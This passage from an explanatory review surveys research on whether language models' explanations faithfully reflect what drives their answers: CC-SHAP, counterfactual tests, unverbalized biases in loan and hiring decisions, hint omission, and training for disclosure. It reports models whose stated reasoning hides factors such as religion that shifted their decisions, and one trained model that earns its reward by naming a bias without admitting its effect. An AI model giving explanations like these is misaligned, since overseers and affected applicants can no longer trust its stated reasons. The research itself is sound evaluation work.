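$$r_j = \frac{\phi_j}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

3. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the results.
4. Compare the two lists of shares. With $a_j$ for the answer and $e_j$ for the explanation, the score is their cosine similarity:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j a_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}$$

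The score is 1 if the input words contributed in the same proportions to the answer and the explanation, and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. It is negative if words that made the answer more likely tended to make the explanation less likely. In the earlier example, a model reacts to the word "sleeping" and then explains that nobody can eat and sleep at once. If the answer depended on "sleeping" alone, and the explanation depended equally on "eating" and "sleeping", the score would be about 0.71. If the explanation depended only on "eating", the score would be 0.

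Average CC-SHAP scores ranged from −0.37 to 0.35, so the models generally used the input quite differently when answering and when explaining. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tended to score higher than the base versions. For explanations written after the answer on e-SNLI, the base Llama 2 7B scored −0.11 and the chat version 0.13. The Falcon models showed no clear pattern, and Parcalabescu and Frank could neither find nor rule out a relationship between score and model size. Of the existing tests, the counterfactual test agreed with CC-SHAP most often.

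CC-SHAP gives a graded score and doesn't need a researcher to decide whether an explanation mentions something. But it reveals less about the model's internals than the lie-detector comparison suggests, because Shapley values also come from changing the input and observing the output. The method also doesn't account for what the explanation means. An explanation could depend on exactly the same input words as the answer, misdescribe how they affected the answer, and still score 1.

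### The reply from Camburu's group

Siegel and colleagues replied in an appendix to the 2024 paper. They argued that if changing an input changes the model's output, this shows that the model's true reasoning process depends on that input in that context, and we can then check whether the explanation reflects this dependence. That fits Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, which Parcalabescu and Frank also accept.

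Siegel and colleagues added that looking inside a model does not guarantee a sound test. They gave the example of Contrast-Consistent Search, which used a model's internal activity to detect when it gives an answer it "knows" is untrue. Other researchers later found that the method often picked up features unrelated to knowledge. Siegel and colleagues suggested that reliable measurement may need both kinds of test.

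The first argument is convincing when an explanation fails a test, because an explanation that omits what changed the answer is unfaithful, whatever we later learn about the model's internals. Parcalabescu and Frank have the stronger case when an explanation passes, and Atanasova, Camburu and their co-authors had already conceded that passing their own tests does not prove an explanation faithful. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a test that can only reveal unfaithfulness should be called a faithfulness test.

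In a later version of their paper, Parcalabescu and Frank noted that the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), like CC-SHAP, uses model probabilities. They thought this avoided the difficulty of comparing the meaning of outputs, but they still classed the CCT as a test of self-consistency. Some of the difficulty remains, because the CCT still has to search the explanation for the inserted word.

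The CCT's main improvement over the original counterfactual test seems to come from also counting insertions that had no effect, rather than from using probabilities. Siegel and colleagues (2025) compared the CCT with their phi-CCT, which records only whether the top answer changed. Scores on the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in CCT scores, compared with 9% for the original test.

### Evidence on the measures themselves

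Parcalabescu and Frank wrote that nobody had a ground truth for faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava tried to create one with their edited models. None of the seven measures they tested beat the chance score of 0.5 on every task and model.

CC-SHAP did best of the three metrics that apply to explanations written after the answer, but the other two were at a disadvantage in this benchmark because they gave yes-or-no scores. CC-SHAP's results also varied widely. On a task about analogies between cities and countries, it scored 0.898 with one model and 0.345 with the other. The edits worked worst on that task. In the researchers' own check, the edited models gave a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation less than half the time. On the other three tasks, CC-SHAP scored between 0.466 and 0.560, close to guessing.

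Graded versions of Lanham's tests were also unreliable. On a fact-checking task, the filler test scored 0.824 with one model and 0.280 with the other. The paraphrasing test was the most consistent, beating chance in five of eight comparisons.

These results support the point that a measure that aims to get closer to a model's workings is not necessarily more accurate. They don't show that the CCT is better, since the benchmark did not include it. The ground truth is also somewhat artificial, because in the main experiments the researchers put the altered facts into the prompt and supplied the explanations themselves, so the models were not explaining their own answers. But an editing method that changes the model's parameters gave results that correlated strongly with these on the three tasks where the researchers could use it.

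Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that tests which alter the input, including both sides' methods (the counterfactual test and CC-SHAP), are unsuitable for language models. They want researchers to pay more attention to whether explanations help people make decisions, but accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

One objection is that models can give different answers to the same input, so a single run proves little. This applies to some tests more than others. When Parcalabescu and Frank repeated their experiments three times on one task, the results of the existing tests varied considerably, while those of CC-SHAP hardly changed. Siegel and colleagues had reduced the problem by always taking the model's most probable next token and keeping the rest of the prompt fixed.

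A second objection is that trivial edits, such as removing a comma, can change a model's answer. The answer then depends on the comma, so an explanation that gives only sensible reasons is incomplete. But failing to mention a comma is importantly different from failing to mention a bias, and a test that counts both as unfaithful will exaggerate the problem. Researchers could estimate this exaggeration by measuring how often meaningless edits change the answer, which Herrewijnen and colleagues say existing evaluations rarely do.

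They also point out that a model may ignore the input and answer from stored knowledge. For the counterfactual test, this mostly means that inserted words have no effect, leaving nothing to check. The problem may be more serious for CC-SHAP, which converts contributions into shares and so can give a word a large share of the influence even when the whole input barely affected the answer.

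## Model size, unmentioned biases and training, 2025 to 2026

The 2024 experiments covered three sizes of Llama 2, too few to show whether explanations become more faithful as models improve. Siegel and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on 75 models from 13 families. Those with published sizes ranged from 500 million to 72 billion parameters. They used 20,000 random-word insertions for each of the same three datasets, keeping only the 5% of candidates that a language model rated most natural.

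Of these models, 41 had been trained to follow instructions, so the researchers could also ask them for explanations of a specified length, without showing them human-written examples.

Even large models gave explanations that left out words that had changed their answers. In one e-SNLI pair, an older man is sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the hypothesis is that he is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When "building" was changed to "greyish building", the model gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8% and explained only that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors.

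### The phi-CCT and F-AUROC

The CCT needs the probability of each label, which companies do not always release, while the phi-CCT needs only the answers. The phi-CCT is the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it, each recorded as yes or no.

Suppose that 10 of 100 insertions change the answer. The explanations mention 6 of those 10, and 9 of the other 90.

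| | Mentioned | Omitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed the answer | 6 | 4 |
| Did not change it | 9 | 81 |

Multiply the two cells where mention and effect agree, subtract the product of the other two, and divide by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

$$\text{phi-CCT} = \frac{6 \times 81 - 4 \times 9}{\sqrt{10 \times 90 \times 15 \times 85}} \approx 0.42$$

The original counterfactual test would look only at the top row and give 60%.

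A weakness of both correlations is that they depend on how often insertions change the answer. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. At that rate, with the example's mention rates (60% and 10%), the phi-CCT would fall to about 0.19, even though the model would be explaining itself no differently. Unnecessary mentions would far outnumber useful ones, which is why the CCT favours concise explanations.

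F-AUROC avoids this by treating an explanation as a detector of influential insertions. The researchers ask for explanations under five length settings, from very concise to very comprehensive. For each setting, they plot the share of influential insertions that the explanations mention against the share of uninfluential ones. The score is the area under the outer boundary of these points and ranges from 0.5 (mentions carry no information) to 1 (perfect). If the example above were the only setting, the score would be 0.75, however rare the influential insertions were.

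### Larger models scored higher

Within each family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores. All the metrics rose with task accuracy, and F-AUROC followed it most closely. Instruction training let the researchers control length but did not clearly improve the trade-off between mentioning what mattered and leaving out what didn't.

Lanham's opposite trend with size was about causal faithfulness, so it does not contradict this one.

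The bigger worry is the choice of tasks. Siegel and colleagues point out that on ordinary common-sense questions, plausible and faithful explanations probably don't conflict for an accurate model. If a model answers for the reasons a person would, training it to sound convincing also makes its explanations more faithful. The trend may not hold where a plausible explanation would conceal something, such as prejudice or deception, the cases that people who monitor reasoning most want to catch.

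### Factors that models don't cite

Decisions about people come closer to those cases, since a model trained to please human raters may avoid giving someone's religion as a reason. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, including Camburu, looked for "unverbalized biases", factors that systematically shift a model's decisions but rarely appear as reasons in its chain-of-thought. A shift doesn't have to be unfair to count as a bias in this sense.

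Earlier studies of this kind tested factors that researchers had picked by hand. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search:

1. Sort the applications into 10 groups of similar ones and take three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications, without seeing the tested model's responses, and suggests factors that might affect the decision.
2. Drop any factor that the tested model already cites in more than 30% of its responses to the original applications.
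3. Have a language model write two versions of each application, one that adds the factor and one that removes it. Another model throws out factors whose two versions also differ in other ways.
4. Run the tested model on both versions and collect the pairs where its decision changes. If the factor has no effect, changes in the two directions should be about equally common. A statistical test checks for an imbalance, with a stricter threshold the more factors there are.
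5. Drop the factor if the model cites it in more than 30% of the changed decisions.

The three tasks were choosing whom to interview for a software job, approving loans and admitting university applicants. The seven models, all from 2025, were Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4.

Adding one sentence about the applicant's religion to a loan application changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, even though the finances were identical. In one response the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, and in the other it judged that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the ratio. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the changed decisions.

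The 12.4% needs careful interpretation because decisions changed in both directions, and only the imbalance shows that religion had an effect. Some of the changes may have had nothing to do with religion, so an explanation that omitted it in those cases was not necessarily wrong. But random changes can't explain the 3.7-point imbalance, and the reasoning mostly left religion's effect unmentioned.

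The detected effects were small, between 1.5 and 6 points. Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues also checked the method by instructing a model to favour or penalise certain factors. The method found 85% of the biases they had told the model to hide, and correctly excluded all those they had told it to state.

### Factors that models do cite

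The search excluded many factors because the models cited them. Religion in loan decisions counted as unmentioned for Claude Sonnet 4, but the other six models cited it too often for it to count. Spanish ability in hiring counted as unmentioned only for QwQ-32B. On the loan task, the filters for cited factors removed 97% of the suggestions for QwQ-32B.

However, the search can exclude a factor that the model did not report honestly, because the study counts a factor as cited even if the model dismisses it. Grok often mentioned applicants' demographics, and in loan decisions it described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". A model could write that and still let demographics affect its decision. Arcuschin and colleagues list this among the limitations of their filter.

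They conclude that monitoring only a model's stated reasoning will miss some of what drives its decisions, since every model they tested was influenced by at least one factor it didn't mention. This holds whether or not the model concealed the factor deliberately. They recommend paired-input tests like theirs as a second source of evidence.

### Explanations still help with prediction

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues, including Siegel but not Camburu, reached a more favourable result. They gave 18 models real records, such as the profiles of heart patients, and asked for a yes-or-no prediction and an explanation. Five other models then guessed what each model would answer for a similar record that differed in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it.

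If $A_0$ is the accuracy of the guesses without the explanation and $A_1$ the accuracy with it, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

On normalized simulatability gain (NSG), an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% scores 0.30. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37.

Any sensible explanation might help with guessing, so the researchers swapped in explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. NSG was then 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points lower, depending on the family. The gap is small, but it suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its own decisions that other models' explanations lack. Most of the benefit did not depend on that information.

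Some explanations made the guesses worse, and between about 5% and 15% led all five guessing models to the wrong answer. In a dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

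The trend with size was also less clear than in the 2025 study. Scores rose steadily with size for Qwen 3 and tended to rise for Gemma 3, but showed no pattern among the companies' closed models. Mayne and colleagues suggest that increasing size stops helping once a model is moderately capable.

These results are compatible with the evidence of hidden factors in loan decisions. Religion shifted Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by less than four points, so an explanation that never mentions religion can still help someone predict most of its decisions. A factor with such a small effect barely changes an average over many predictions, however objectionable it is. Mayne and colleagues also tested only settings where models had no clear incentive to misreport, and leave open how far their findings apply elsewhere.

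### Is an omission unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to tests that count reasoning as unfaithful because it omits a hint. They argue that a short text cannot report everything that happens inside a large network, so an omission may only show that the explanation is incomplete.

They gave models hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", or marked an option with black squares. In three small models, the reasoning did not mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava then offered three kinds of evidence that this figure exaggerates unfaithfulness.

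They first applied other tests to the reasoning that had failed. With one model and one type of hint, replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer in 60% of cases, so the reasoning had influenced the answer. This shows causal faithfulness, but the complaint was about explanatory faithfulness.

They also sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. For one model with the professor hint, the chance was close to 90% with 16 responses. But a model that mentions the hint in only one response out of eight would reach 88% with 16, and most people read one response. For hints given as black squares or metadata, extra responses made little difference for the small models.

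Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning that a model had written with a hint present and attached it to the same question without the hint. The hinted answer still became more likely, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. So the reasoning influenced the answer and didn't just justify a decision already made. But this is hardly reassuring for someone monitoring the model, because the hint shaped the reasoning in a way the reader can't see.

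They detected mentions with a language model that found only 31% of the real ones, and only 36% of those it flagged were real. They repeated the first comparison on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held.

The criticism applies to the original counterfactual test, which fails an explanation for a single omission. It applies less to the phi-CCT, which allows omissions and measures whether mentions follow influence. The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful explanations also matters less for monitoring than for theory. If religion affected a loan decision and the explanation doesn't mention it, the reader is uninformed in either case.

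### Training models to mention what mattered

In July 2026, Cheah and colleagues tried to directly improve the explanations given by Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They inserted either random words or opinions that favoured a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The models answered first and explained afterwards, so the experiment did not train chain-of-thought in the strict sense.

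The training method was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. An explanation scored 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or omitted one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions in the data had changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned them would earn only half the points.

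The table gives phi-CCT scores before and after training. "Familiar" means unseen questions from the two datasets used in training (e-SNLI and Social-IQA), and "new" means questions from two other datasets (ComVE and StrategyQA).

| Model and insertion | Familiar, before | Familiar, after | New, before | New, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
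| Qwen, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

The improvement on familiar datasets is large. Only the training with opinions clearly carried over to new datasets, and it did so much better for Qwen than for Llama. The opinions follow the same few sentence patterns in every dataset, which may have made them easier to recognise.

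Cheah and colleagues also tried supervised training, giving the model correct yes-or-no answers to whether an inserted word had changed its decision. The model became much better at answering this question on familiar datasets, but the improvement did not carry over to its ordinary explanations, in which it often wrote that the word had not affected its decision.

The paper's text gives the two methods identical scores for opinions, 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen, but its tables list both figures under reinforcement learning and show 0.592 for supervised Qwen. The supervised Llama rows look mislabelled, because they show the model doing far better on the kind of insertion it had not trained on. The two sets of scores measure different skills in any case.

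A similar mix-up affects the evidence on whether training with one kind of insertion helps with the other. The text reports a score of 0.178 for Llama trained on random words and tested on opinions, and cites this as a hint that the model had learned a general rule about disclosure. In the tables, 0.178 is the score for the model trained on opinions and tested on random words. The model trained on random words and tested on opinions scored 0.057, barely above the 0.038 before training. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction on familiar datasets.

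Before training, the researchers recorded which insertions changed the answer. They did not repeat this later, so those labels may have become outdated as the model changed. They tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters and did not measure whether the models became worse at the tasks. Explanations also became shorter, especially when they did not mention the insertion, and this could remove context that a reader needs.

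A model can also mention a bias without revealing that the bias changed its answer. In one example, a colleague's opinion changed Qwen's answer to C. After training, the model gave its usual argument for C and added that the colleague's answer was correct, which earned the full reward.

### Doctors reading AI explanations

In her November 2025 talk at King's College London, Camburu presented the faithfulness tests together with a study of how explanations affect the people who read them. For that study, *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues asked 85 clinicians and medical students to judge an AI system's advice on chest X-rays. Each participant saw 80 images, 20 in each of four conditions: advice alone, with a text explanation, with a saliency map (which highlights the regions that influenced the system), and with both. They chose the images so that 70% of the advice was right.

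Participants liked the text explanations best but were no more accurate overall with them. When the advice was wrong, people with text explanations were right 6.2 percentage points less often than people with saliency maps, and 7.3 points less often than people with both. Participants were misled most when wrong advice came with an explanation containing relatively accurate medical information. They were then about 10% more likely to agree with the system than if they had seen no explanation.

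The same trust helped when the advice was right but the explanation was poor, and people with text explanations did 6.6 points better than people with saliency maps. This was probably because they were more willing to agree with the system in general, rather than better at judging it. They agreed with 67.3% of the advice, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

Three radiologists had rated whether each explanation was medically correct, not whether it was faithful. The text generator was trained on real radiology reports and wrote its explanation after the system had chosen a diagnosis, much like the predict-then-explain models of 2018. The study therefore shows how persuasive such text can be, but not whether more faithful text would have helped participants catch more errors.

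Adding a saliency map to the text helped when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice (accurate explanations for right advice, poor ones for wrong advice). In those cases, participants who saw both the map and the text were right 7.1 points more often than those who saw only the text, and 6.3 points more often than those who saw no explanation.
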